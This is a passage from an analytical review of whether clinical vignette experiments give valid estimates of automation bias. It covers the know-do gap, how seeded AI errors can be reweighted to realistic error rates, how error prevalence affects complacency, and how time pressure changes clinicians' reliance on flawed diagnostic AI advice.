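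Most of the evidence that vignettes are valid comes from low-risk conditions, as Bianchini, Pereira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surveys in clinical research*. One exception is a French study, *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* (Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud, 2015), which turned the files of women who had bled severely after childbirth into vignettes that unfolded in steps. Thirty obstetricians each answered four vignettes, without knowing that two described patients they had treated themselves at least a year earlier. For their own patients, their final choice of treatment matched what they had done in 49 of 60 cases (82%). For patients a colleague had treated, it matched the colleague's choice in 29 of 60 (48%).

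The vignettes therefore measured something particular to each doctor. The obstetricians showed little sign of recognising their own patients, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. When Rousseau's team asked them to pick the two vignettes closest to cases they had managed, only one of the 30 picked the right pair, while guessing would have produced about five. Another 26 picked one of their own cases and one of another doctor's.

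In five of the mismatched cases, the obstetrician had removed the real patient's uterus immediately but tried other treatments first in the vignette. Rousseau's team suggests that a vignette can't reproduce the urgency of a haemorrhage, and that doctors may give the answer they know the guidelines recommend.

### Knowing and doing

Studies in poorer countries often found that clinicians did much less for patients than they said they would in vignettes. *The Quality of Medical Advice in Low-Income Countries* (Das, Hammer and Leonard, 2008) reviews work from Tanzania, India, Indonesia and Paraguay that used vignettes to measure what doctors knew and direct observation to measure what they did. Researchers call the difference the know-do gap.

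*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) compared how 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, answered vignettes with what they did in practice. Of these practitioners, 80% had no medical degree. Each answered two vignettes in an interview, one about a two-year-old with diarrhoea and one about a child with pneumonia. One interviewer read out scripted replies to the practitioner's questions while another noted the questions. Each practitioner also received an unannounced visit from an actor playing the father of a sick two-year-old who had stayed at home. The child had diarrhoea in 178 of these visits and pneumonia in 162.

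The right treatment for the diarrhoea was oral rehydration salts, which are cheap and easy to find. In the vignette, 72.4% of practitioners said they would give the salts, often along with unnecessary drugs, but only 17.4% gave them to the actor. The share who prescribed potentially harmful drugs and no salts was 20.9% in the vignette and 71.9% with the actor.

Mohanan's team describes the gap for pneumonia as small. In the vignette, 11.8% of practitioners prescribed drugs but no antibiotic, compared with 14.8% with the actor. However, another 21.0% gave the actor no drugs, compared with 4.7% in the vignette, so the share who prescribed antibiotics fell from 83.5% in the vignette to 64.2% with the actor. Some of that fall may have been good practice, since a third of the practitioners asked the father to bring the child in and the study did not record referrals to hospital.

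The figures for diagnosis are the most relevant to experiments with AI. Nearly every practitioner named a disease in the diarrhoea vignette, and 73.8% named the right one. Only 6.2% gave the actor any diagnosis, and 3.4% gave the right one. The rates fell because practitioners treated the child without stating a diagnosis, not because they had become worse at recognising diarrhoea. A diagnosis score therefore measures an answer that the vignette required but that practitioners rarely gave in ordinary practice.

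The gap also appears outside Bihar. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes research in China and Delhi in which the same providers first saw an actor with symptoms of tuberculosis and some weeks later answered a matching vignette. Providers were more likely to use a chest X-ray or sputum test in the vignette, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. In Ethiopia, *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* found that 35.7% of community health workers had good knowledge of the signs of pneumonia but only 19.8% had checked for them. The gap was reversed for one item, blood in the stool, which more workers asked about (42.6%) than had named as something to ask about (32.0%), although that difference could be due to chance.

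Well-trained doctors in a rich country can show a gap as well. In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) sent actors unannounced to 34 Dutch general practitioners, posing as patients with headache, diarrhoea, shoulder pain and diabetes. Five months later, the doctors saw the same four cases, played by different actors, in what they knew was a test at the medical school. The study therefore compared practice with an examination, not with written vignettes. The doctors carried out 72% of the obligatory steps in the test and 55% in their own practices. In the test they also took more than twice as many unnecessary steps and spent 56 minutes on the four cases, compared with 39 in their practices.

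In the systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009) looked for substitutes for direct observation that reflect what clinicians do. They judged the evidence for three commonly used substitutes to be "very limited". Little research existed, so the review left open whether the substitutes work. The studies in Bihar, China and Delhi have since added much more evidence.

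### Why the studies disagree

American physicians did slightly more for actors posing as patients than they wrote in their vignette answers, while the Dutch and Indian practitioners did much less in practice than in the artificial setting.

| Study | What the score counts | Vignette or test | Unannounced actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* | Recommended steps | 71.0% | 76.2% |
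| Peabody and colleagues | Recommended steps | 68% | 73% |
| Rethans and colleagues | Obligatory steps | 72% | 55% |
| Mohanan and colleagues | Practitioners giving rehydration salts for diarrhoea | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Mohanan and colleagues | Practitioners giving antibiotics for pneumonia | 83.5% | 64.2% |

Defenders of vignettes attribute some of the disagreement to format. Fritsche and Peabody list the know-do gap among the concerns about the method, and reply that "all vignettes are not the same". Some imitate a whole visit, and others are closer to a short-answer exam. A list of options reminds doctors of things to do, which should raise their scores, whereas doctors filling in a blank box get no credit for anything they would do but don't bother to type. The blank box could explain why Peabody's physicians did a little worse on screen than in person. It can't explain the results in Bihar,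 where the practitioners also had to think of every question and treatment themselves. Rousseau's obstetricians chose from a list and still matched their own past decisions fairly well.

Cases also differ in how much information they give clinicians. Mohanan's practitioners asked the actors fewer than a third of the essential questions, and a practitioner who never asks about rapid breathing can't use the answer. Jabbour's survey listed all the findings. A vignette like that tests whether clinicians can interpret findings, but not whether they would have obtained them.

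Incentives probably account for most of the largest gaps. A provider's answer to a vignette has no consequences for the provider. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, researchers told providers that the patient in the vignette would answer any question and comply with any instruction, but a real patient may refuse to travel or pay for an X-ray. More than half of the unqualified practitioners in Bihar sold drugs as part of their work, and those who worked longer weeks asked the actors fewer questions. Peabody's physicians worked in veterans' hospitals and large private centres. In the 2004 study, they knew that an actor might visit during the coming year, which may have kept their standards up.

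The instructions matter for a similar reason, because they can determine whether a vignette measures a doctor's best work or usual practice. Rethans told his doctors to do their best, free of time pressure, and said that he would assess the quality of their consultations. Four years earlier, Rethans and van Boven (1987), in *Simulated patients in general practice*, had sent actors portraying a urinary tract infection to 48 general practitioners and followed up with a written version of the case. That time they asked the doctors how they would handle the case in real practice, and overall scores were much the same for the visits and the written version. The two studies are only loosely comparable, since the earlier one covered a single complaint and used a different format.

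Finally, some of the studies tested whether a group's average was right, and others tested whether an individual's score was. If 20 doctors swapped their scores at random, the average would stay the same, but a doctor's score would no longer be evidence of how that doctor performed. Rethans's test failed on both counts. The doctors' averages were lower in practice than in the test, and the correlation between their total scores in the two settings was −0.04, so a doctor's test score was useless for predicting that doctor's everyday work.

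His team divided the share of actions that were obligatory by the length of the consultation, found a correlation of 0.45 between test and practice, and concluded that tests can predict practice once efficiency and time are taken into account. That conclusion seems generous, because the correlation was only 0.08 for the share of obligatory actions alone and 0.49 for consultation time. The combined measure may show little more than that doctors who are quick in tests are also quick in practice. On the other hand, with only four cases per doctor the scores are noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero.

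High agreement between an artificial case and a real one can be just as misleading. Aung, Montagu and colleagues (2012), in *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, watched 20 practitioners in Myanmar examine a feverish child and, a few days later, a life-size doll brought in by an actor. Agreement on history-taking was 91.9%, but 92.8% was expected by chance, because most practitioners scored near the top both times. The practitioners also knew both times that someone was watching, so the study could not detect a gap between observed and unobserved care.

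For automation bias, the group average matters more than individual scores. Jabbour and Qazi measured how groups of clinicians responded to wrong advice, and a group result can be reliable even if individual scores are unstable. But a hospital should not assume that a short set of vignettes can identify which of its doctors will follow bad suggestions.

### The laboratory effect

Reading images on a screen is the clinical task most like a vignette experiment, because the radiologist usually doesn't meet the patient in either setting. Even so, radiologists perform differently in the two settings. Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, had nine experienced radiologists read screening mammograms for a study. Each radiologist had already read some of the mammograms in the clinic, and others were new to all nine. The researchers compared the radiologists' recommendations to recall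 women for further tests with those originally made in the clinic.

The radiologists performed better on average in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another. Their better performance in the clinic is the reverse of the know-do gap, and it would be hard to explain by missing information about how a real patient looks or talks.

The laboratory readings differed from the clinical ones in two ways. They didn't affect whether a woman was called back for more tests, and the images included a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does, which can change how readily a reader calls an image suspicious. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. It does suggest that radiologists may be more accurate at work than in reading experiments, and that such experiments may exaggerate the differences between readers. Both cautions apply to the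 mammogram experiment with purported AI advice, in which experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones.

### When the level is wrong but the effect is right

All of these gaps are in how well clinicians perform. Experiments on diagnostic AI mainly report how much wrong advice changes that performance, and an experiment can measure either the level or the change accurately while getting the other wrong.

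Suppose that doctors in a clinic diagnose 60% of cases correctly unaided and 48% after a wrong suggestion. In vignettes that lay out all the findings, the same doctors get 75% and 63%. The vignettes overstate the level by 15 points, but the effect is 12 points in both settings, because the subtraction removes anything that adds the same amount to both conditions:

(60 + 15) − (48 + 15) = 60 − 48 = 12

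Now suppose that doctors score 60% on the vignettes unaided and 40% after a wrong suggestion. The unaided score matches their score in practice, but the measured effect is 20 points instead of 12. Checking that unaided doctors score the same in both settings would not reveal the overestimate.

Even in the first example, where accuracy drops by 12 points in both settings, the switching rate differs. If wrong suggestions never correct a clinician's mistake, the rate is 16% in the vignettes (12 out of 75) and 20% in the clinic (12 out of 60). The drop in points corresponds to d × s in the chain from suggestion to injury, so a researcher who multiplies the vignettes' switching rate by the clinic's own value of d would predict a drop of 9.6 points instead of 12. If the clinic's 20% rate also held in the vignettes, they would show a drop of 15 points, and applying that drop to the clinic would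 overstate the harm. When unaided accuracy differs between the settings, at most one of the two measures can stay the same, and the experiment alone can't show which.

If the cause of a distortion is unrelated to how clinicians use advice, it cancels out when scores with and without AI are compared. An overly strict marking scheme, for example, might lower every score by about the same amount. The distortion remains if the same feature of the experiment also makes advice easier or harder to resist. A vignette that sets out every finding raises unaided accuracy, but it also shows the reader the evidence against a wrong suggestion, so it may understate the effect of wrong advice. Low stakes could lead an experiment to overstate that effect if participants accept suggestions to finish sooner. Very easy or very hard cases hide effects because almost nobody changes their answer.

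Because of the know-do gap, a vignette experiment could overstate an effect. If a training course taught every practitioner in Bihar to give rehydration salts for diarrhoea, the vignette score could rise by almost 28 points, from 72.4% to 100%. In practice, about 24 practitioners gave the salts for every 100 who said they would. If that ratio held, actual treatment would rise by less than 7 points. Mohanan and colleagues conclude that training aimed at knowledge alone is insufficient.

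A diagnostic suggestion also works by changing what the clinician believes, so it can harm a patient only if the clinician acts on that belief. A practitioner who gives antibiotics to nearly everyone will prescribe much the same drugs whatever disease the software suggests. More of the effect measured in vignettes should carry over to patients where treatment follows closely from diagnosis, as it is supposed to in a hospital.

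There is some evidence that vignettes can detect differences between groups of doctors. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, vignette scores varied in the expected direction between sites and levels of training. But those differences already existed, and an experiment on AI has to show how the same doctors would respond to a change.

Better evidence on effects comes from political science. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with real votes in Swiss municipalities that had decided foreign residents' citizenship applications by referendum. Voters had received a description of each applicant, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic changed the vote. They estimated the same effects in a survey that showed hypothetical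 applicants to a sample from the same population. The most accurate survey design showed two applicants side by side, and its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of those from the real votes.

So information can affect hypothetical choices in much the same way as real ones, at least when the two tasks are very similar. The Swiss task was unusually easy to imitate in a survey, because the real voters were already choosing from short written profiles. They did not have to examine anybody or find a correct answer. Diagnostic experiments also usually show one patient at a time, rather than the side-by-side comparison that worked best in the Swiss study.

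The closest medical equivalent is probably a specialist who reads images or written referrals at a desk. Gur's radiologists did that kind of work and their level of performance still shifted, but nobody gave them advice, so the study can't show whether the effect of advice would have shifted too. Peabody, Mohanan and Rethans did not test advice either. A direct test would give the same clinicians the same wrong suggestions in vignettes and in practice, and compare the two drops in accuracy. Deliberately misleading doctors about real patients would be unethical, but unannounced actors could stand in for the patients.

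Without such a test, the 73% accuracy of Jabbour's unaided clinicians is a poor guide to accuracy on any particular ward. The 11.3-point drop with biased models is more likely to hold there, provided the survey did not also change how much clinicians relied on the models' ratings.

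## What difference does it make that so many suggestions are wrong by design?

Half of the AI ratings in Jabbour's main comparison came from a biased model. A hospital would probably stop using a tool that misled its doctors half the time, so tools that stay in use should be wrong less often. If errors were rarer, clinicians would have fewer to follow, but they might also check the software less carefully, and the errors would affect different patients.

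### Why experimenters use so many errors

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 35 clinicians short videos describing injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In six of the videos, a simulated AI made one recommendation about each treatment, so every participant was assigned 12 recommendations, 3 of them wrong. The researchers wanted enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. They chose 75% accuracy, a level earlier studies had used, and warned participants that the system could occasionally make mistakes.

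Qazi's team instead put the six vignettes in random order so that participants could not detect a pattern, according to the trial's registration in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

As Goddard argued, a realistic error rate would leave researchers with too few errors to study. The 22 physicians in Qazi's treatment arm had 66 chances between them to follow a wrong recommendation. With an AI error rate of 5%, they would have had about 7. To reach 66 at that rate, each physician would have needed to complete 60 vignettes, which would take twelve and a half hours at the pace the trial allowed.

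Some researchers use an AI's own mistakes instead of inserting errors. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment that left GPT-4's errors in place to approximate routine use. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 Japanese experiment in which half of the physicians saw a program's list of ten possible diseases with each of 16 vignettes. Eight of the lists did not include the right diagnosis.

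Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, also used natural errors. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each, most of them about diagnosis or treatment. The physicians answered first on their own, then again after seeing an LLM's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The published counts imply that the LLM was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions.

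| Experiment | Wrong suggestions | Share | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 | 50% | Models trained to be biased |
| Qazi and colleagues, treatment arm | 3 of 6 | 50% | Inserted into ChatGPT-4o's recommendations |
| *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | 3 of 6 | 50% | Inserted into ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations |
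| *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* | 8 of 16 | 50% | The program's own |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | 3 of 12 | 25% | Inserted into a simulated AI's recommendations |
| Mammogram study in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 12 of 50 | 24% | Inserted into purported AI ratings |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 of 736 | 12.5% | The LLM's own |

### Diluting the errors

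If wrong suggestions do all the damage, the average loss of accuracy equals the AI error rate multiplied by the loss per wrong suggestion. This makes it possible to reweight an experiment's result for a different error rate. Qazi's trial found an adjusted gap of 18.3 points on the top diagnosis, averaged over six cases, three of them with flawed recommendations:

loss per flawed case = 18.3 ÷ 0.5 = 36.6 points

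loss at a 5% error rate = 36.6 × 0.05 = 1.8 points

Applying the same steps to the ends of the confidence interval gives a loss of 1.0 to 2.7 points, and applying them to the raw gap of 14.4 points gives a loss of 1.4. So the trial result, which looks alarming, amounts to one or two more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients than if the advice were always right.

The calculation assumes that the two arms did equally well on the unflawed cases, which can't be checked from the averages in the trial's abstract. Physicians who noticed a flawed recommendation may have started to doubt the good ones too. In that case, part of the gap came from the unflawed cases, and the loss per flawed case is smaller than 37 points. For example, if the treatment arm did 6 points worse on the unflawed cases, the loss on the flawed ones would be about 31 points.

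NEJM Clinician reported that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, those who did consult it lost about 52 points when its recommendation was flawed (36.6 ÷ 0.7). With the same 5% error rate, a clinic that showed the advice to everyone would lose an average of 2.6 points instead of 1.8.

Any figure given per case rather than per wrong suggestion needs the same treatment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support. They changed a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of them, which the study reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%, and changed a wrong judgement to a right one in 29. Both numbers depend on how often that AI was wrong, so neither would hold for a more accurate AI.

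Dilution can even change whether a tool appears to help or harm. In Jabbour's survey, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points over the baseline, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. A hospital where half the ratings came from the biased model would lose 4.2 points on average. If only 5% did, it would gain 2.2. The gains and losses balance when about 20% of ratings are biased. (This isn't quite an AI error rate, because the standard model also made some mistakes of its own.)

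The same is true of the dermatology study. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians' accuracy rose 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%, after they saw the LLM's answers. Based on the study's counts, accuracy rose by 16.1 points when the LLM was right and fell by 18.5 points when it was wrong. If half of the LLM's answers had been wrong, and physicians had responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the study, accuracy would have fallen by about 1 point.

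Researchers can solve this part of the problem by reporting results separately for right and wrong suggestions. Anyone who knows a particular tool's error rate can then reweight the results to match it. But they would still have to assume that clinicians treat a wrong suggestion the same way whether it is one of three in an afternoon or the first in a month.

### Do people check less when errors are rare?

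Research on automation gives good reason to doubt that assumption, since it has long suggested that people monitor a machine less closely when it seldom fails. A clinician who has caught three bad suggestions out of six has reason to be wary of the next one, while a clinician who has seen two hundred good suggestions in a row may have stopped checking them.

The most relevant measurements come from studies of visual search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The two main explanations are that people who rarely find a target give up searching sooner, and that they want stronger evidence before they report one. Eye-tracking supports the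 first, since people looking for rare targets more often stop before their eyes have landed on the target.

The effect may also exist in clinics. Evans and colleagues (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers into the normal workload of a screening service over six months. The readers missed about 30% of them, a larger share than when cancers were common. But other studies of medical images, including one on chest abnormalities by Gur and colleagues, found that prevalence made little difference.

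If checking an AI's suggestions is like searching for a target, with the AI's errors as the targets, then clinicians should miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. But the analogy is imperfect, because clinicians who check a diagnosis are weighing an argument, not scanning a picture for a shape.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, came closer by adding simulated computer-aided detection to the search. Their 24 participants, who were not radiologists, looked for a cancer in mammograms, some of which had a red box marking a suspicious area. Participants missed a larger share of cancers when only 2% of the images contained one than when half did. The miss rate rose from 2.5% to 14.8% when the box was in the wrong place, and from 1.7% to 25.8% when there was no box. Even when the box was around the cancer, it rose from 0.1% to 5.6%.

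The experiment changed how rare the cancers were, not how rare the software's errors were, so this result doesn't prove that people are more easily misled when errors are rare. In both conditions, the software marked 60% of cancers correctly, put the box in the wrong place for 20%, and showed no box for the other 20%. The low-prevalence condition had far more images without cancer, and therefore far more false alarms. By the trial counts, a box contained a cancer 58% of the time when cancers were common and 5% of the time when they were rare, so nearly all the warnings in the low-prevalence condition were wrong.

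The results also depended on the task. In a later experiment, Kunar and colleagues asked people to look for several kinds of mass instead of one. When the prompt box was in the wrong place, participants missed about a quarter of cancers, whether masses were common or rare, compared with 2% to 3% when it was in the right place. By contrast, Kunar reports that Drew and colleagues, using letters instead of mammograms in 2020, found that incorrect prompts did more damage when the target was rare. The damage was smaller when people had to ask for the prompt.

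Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a written message such as "Cancer Present" and told participants that cancers would be rare. Participants still relied on the software, and relied on it more when a message appeared with every image than when it appeared only with suspicious ones, possibly because people feel free to stop looking once they read that an image is clear. Patterson and Kunar also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on such software after researchers described it as more fallible. This earlier experiment is better evidence than the prevalence studies that users adjust to the error rate they expect.

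### How much does seeing errors change reliance?

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the number of errors directly. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the participant's group. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new tasks, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

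People became only slightly more cautious after more errors. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who took the tool's record at face value would have expected to earn 45, 35 or 25 cents per task, so the tool's value fell by 20 cents between the best and worst records, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents.

The participants were not clinicians, and a bid measures willingness to use a tool, which is closer to u in the chain than to s, the switching rate. Nobody had to decide whether to keep a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. As a rough guide, though, cutting the error rate from 50% to 10% raised reliance by about 29%.

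Clinicians may respond to the pattern of errors as well as their number. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 lay people used an AI tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version was trained on data with too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on that version, whereas their judgement improved with practice on the balanced version. A biased model that keeps making the same kind of mistake, as Jabbour's did, could therefore affect reliance differently from a tool that makes rare, unrelated mistakes.

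Telling clinicians about accuracy may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, one group of physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored significantly higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations. The traffic lights may account for most of the difference, because a benchmark score describes the unaltered model and the researchers had put errors into half of the recommendations.

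Suppose, pessimistically, that rare errors are twice as damaging as frequent ones. Qazi's loss per flawed case would rise from 37 to 73 points, and the average loss at a 5% error rate would rise from 1.8 to 3.7 points. If the loss per flawed case rose by only 29%, as in the bidding experiment, the average loss would be 2.4 points.

Physicians with error-free advice in Qazi's trial got 90.5% of top diagnoses right, so a wrong suggestion can't lower accuracy by more than 90.5 points, even if every physician follows it every time. At a 5% error rate, the average loss is therefore at most 4.5 points. Complacency could make rare errors about two and a half times as damaging as the trial suggests, but that can't offset a tenfold drop in their number. Greater trust would also lead physicians to accept more of the correct suggestions. In the dermatology study, physicians who were wrong at first adopted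 the LLM's right answer only 64% of the time, so acceptance could rise considerably.

The clinical experiments don't show a clear relationship between how often the AI is wrong and how often clinicians give up a right answer. Chanda's physicians saw wrong answers 12.5% of the time and switched in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the LLM was wrong (35%, with a confidence interval from about 22% to 49%). The rate was similar in Qazi's trial, roughly a third, though half of the recommendations there were flawed. Mastrianni's clinicians saw wrong recommendations 25% of the time, but of the 31 who already had the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, only 2 switched to the wrong one. Those recommendations came at the end of the video, after most people had made up their minds, and that timing probably matters more than the error rate.

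A better test would randomly assign clinicians to versions of a tool with different error rates, let them use it for a while, and then give everyone the same few wrong suggestions. The sample would need to be large, because most cases would serve only to build trust.

### Errors fall on hard cases

Reweighting also assumes that an AI's natural errors affect the same sort of patients as the seeded errors. This assumption is probably false, because cases that are hard for AI tend to be hard for doctors too.

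The dermatology study shows how much this can lower d, the chance that the clinician would otherwise have been right. The physicians had been right on their own in 473 of 644 decisions (73%) when the LLM was right, but in only 48 of 92 (52%) when it was wrong. So d is 0.52 for this group and tool. Using the physicians' overall accuracy of 71% instead would overestimate the number of wrong switches by about a third.

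Mastrianni and colleagues tried to reproduce this pattern by placing realistic-looking mistakes in decisions that a statistical model had rated as borderline. Participants had already answered in 58 cases when a wrong recommendation appeared, and 31 of those answers (53%) were right. That is almost the same value of d as in the dermatology study, though it comes from far fewer decisions. An experimenter who puts errors into cases that doctors usually get right will find more switches from right to wrong per error, because more of the initial answers are right.

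The clustering also distorts simple comparisons between good and bad advice. After seeing the LLM's answer, Chanda's physicians were right 90% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Of that 56-point gap, 21 points were there before anyone had seen the LLM's answer, because the cases it got wrong were harder. The rest includes both the help that correct answers gave and the 18.5 points lost to wrong answers. When researchers randomly choose which cases get a wrong suggestion, the difference in difficulty disappears.

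LLMs sometimes fail at tasks that humans find easy. On an easy case, nearly every clinician would be right without the AI, so a wrong suggestion could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. Users may not be any warier after these errors than after errors on hard tasks. In the bidding experiment, Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use of the tool more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance.

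Selection also affects the switching rate. Clinicians are presumably less sure of themselves on hard cases, which would make them easier to talk out of a right answer. They also switch more often when the error looks convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the LLM's citations supported its answer. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when they thought a citation supported the LLM's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) when they thought none did.

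An experimenter who seeded only the first sort of error would report a switching rate eight times as high as one who seeded only the second. The LLM's own errors divided almost evenly between them, which is where the overall rate of 35% comes from. (The ratings don't prove that the citations caused the switches. A physician who already found the LLM's answer persuasive may have been more generous to its sources.)

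*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* provides some evidence of what an LLM's natural errors look like. It classified 928 wrong answers by seven LLMs to difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. The better models of the time rarely lacked the relevant knowledge. Of GPT-4o's errors, 73% came from ignoring a key clue and 19% from misinterpreting one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors came more often from misinterpreting a clue (55%) than from ignoring one (39%).

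A doctor who has noticed a clue that an answer ignores has a good chance of rejecting the answer. A seeded error with a careful argument may explain the clue away and be harder to reject.

### How often are current tools wrong?

All of this depends on how often the AI is wrong in practice, and there is no single figure for that. The most recent estimates for an LLM on published cases come from Chanda and colleagues, who wrote 998 open-ended questions based on dermatology case reports from 2025 or later, which the models could not have seen in training. On the 437 questions for which a search tool found enough evidence, GPT-5 was wrong 23% of the time on its own and 20% with the search results. Llama 4, a weaker model, was wrong 49% of the time on its own and 38% with the search results. On multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, GPT-5 was wrong only 7% of the time, with or without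 search results.

These figures could be too high or too low for an ordinary clinic. Doctors publish case reports about unusual patients, so the questions were probably harder than those in everyday practice, but somebody had already examined the patients and written up the findings clearly. Not all of the questions were about diagnosis. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Expert ratings of live advice, such as those from clinics in Kenya, are a more direct guide to ordinary care.

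Some tools that hospitals have bought are not highly accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model already in clinical use, which found an area under the curve of 0.63. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Patterson and Kunar chose an accuracy of 67% for their mammogram software because estimates for clinical systems ranged from 57% to 85%. For tools like these, an experiment in which a quarter or a third of the suggestions are wrong is fairly realistic.

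Even an accurate tool can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening test that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test is wrong for about 10% of women overall, but only about 7% of those it flags have cancer. A radiologist who follows up the alarms will constantly find errors and may become sceptical, but may never notice the missed cancers, which occur in only 2 of every 1,000 women. A clinician's habits therefore depend on the error rate for each kind of suggestion, which an average over all patients can hide.

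The dermatology study gives values for d and s that come from the same physicians and the same natural errors, which avoids multiplying averages from unrelated studies. Together they imply that about 18.5% of wrong suggestions lead to a wrong switch (0.52 × 0.35). If clinicians read every suggestion, the number of wrong switches per 1,000 patients would be:

| AI error rate | Same switching rate as in the study | Double that rate |
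|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92 | 185 |
| 20% | 37 | 74 |
| 7% | 13 | 26 |
| 5% | 9 | 18 |

The doubled switching rates allow for complacency, which is more plausible when a tool is rarely wrong. Even if clinicians went from wary to complacent, cutting the tool's error rate from 50% to 5% would reduce wrong switches from 92 to 18. At either switching rate, a tool that is wrong 20% of the time produces four times as many wrong switches as one that is wrong 5% of the time, while the allowance for complacency only doubles them. A hospital would therefore learn more about its risk by measuring how often a tool is wrong on its own patients than by finding out whether its doctors would become complacent.

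## Do time pressure and responsibility change how clinicians use wrong advice?

Clinicians at work are short of time and responsible for what happens to the patient, while participants in vignette experiments are usually neither. Many people expect time pressure to make automation bias worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are at the end of a shift. If so, experiments with unhurried participants understate the harm. Responsibility could have the opposite effect, because a clinician who might injure someone and be blamed for it has more reason to check the advice.

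### A ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure directly in a pathology experiment. 28 experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a 10-second countdown. The experiment used the AI's actual estimates, which were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

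Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it put the sample on the correct side of that threshold. The experts made 280 AI-supported estimates with the countdown and 280 without. They made 19 wrong switches in each set, or about 7% of the estimates.

With only 19 switches in each condition, the identical counts are weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 4 percentage points either way, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7% to as much as 11% or lowered it to as little as 3%. No participants repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary inconsistency between estimates made two weeks apart.

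In those 38 cases, the experts' final estimates were 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test the gap, and errors varied so much within each group of 19 that it could easily be chance. The gap may also matter little to patients. If a laboratory acts only on whether an estimate is above or below 25%, an estimate on the wrong side leads to the same mistake whether it is 10 points out or 30.

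A better measure is how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimate, because it uses nearly all of the images:

reliance = |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Here, *I* is the expert's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the expert's final estimate. The result is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert adopts its estimate. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This effect is modest, about as large as the difference between experts one step apart on the study's four-step experience scale.

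Relying more on the AI was not harmful on average. When the experts worked alone, the countdown increased their mean error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI, their mean error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. So even under the countdown, experts using the flawed AI had a slightly lower mean error than experts working alone with no countdown.

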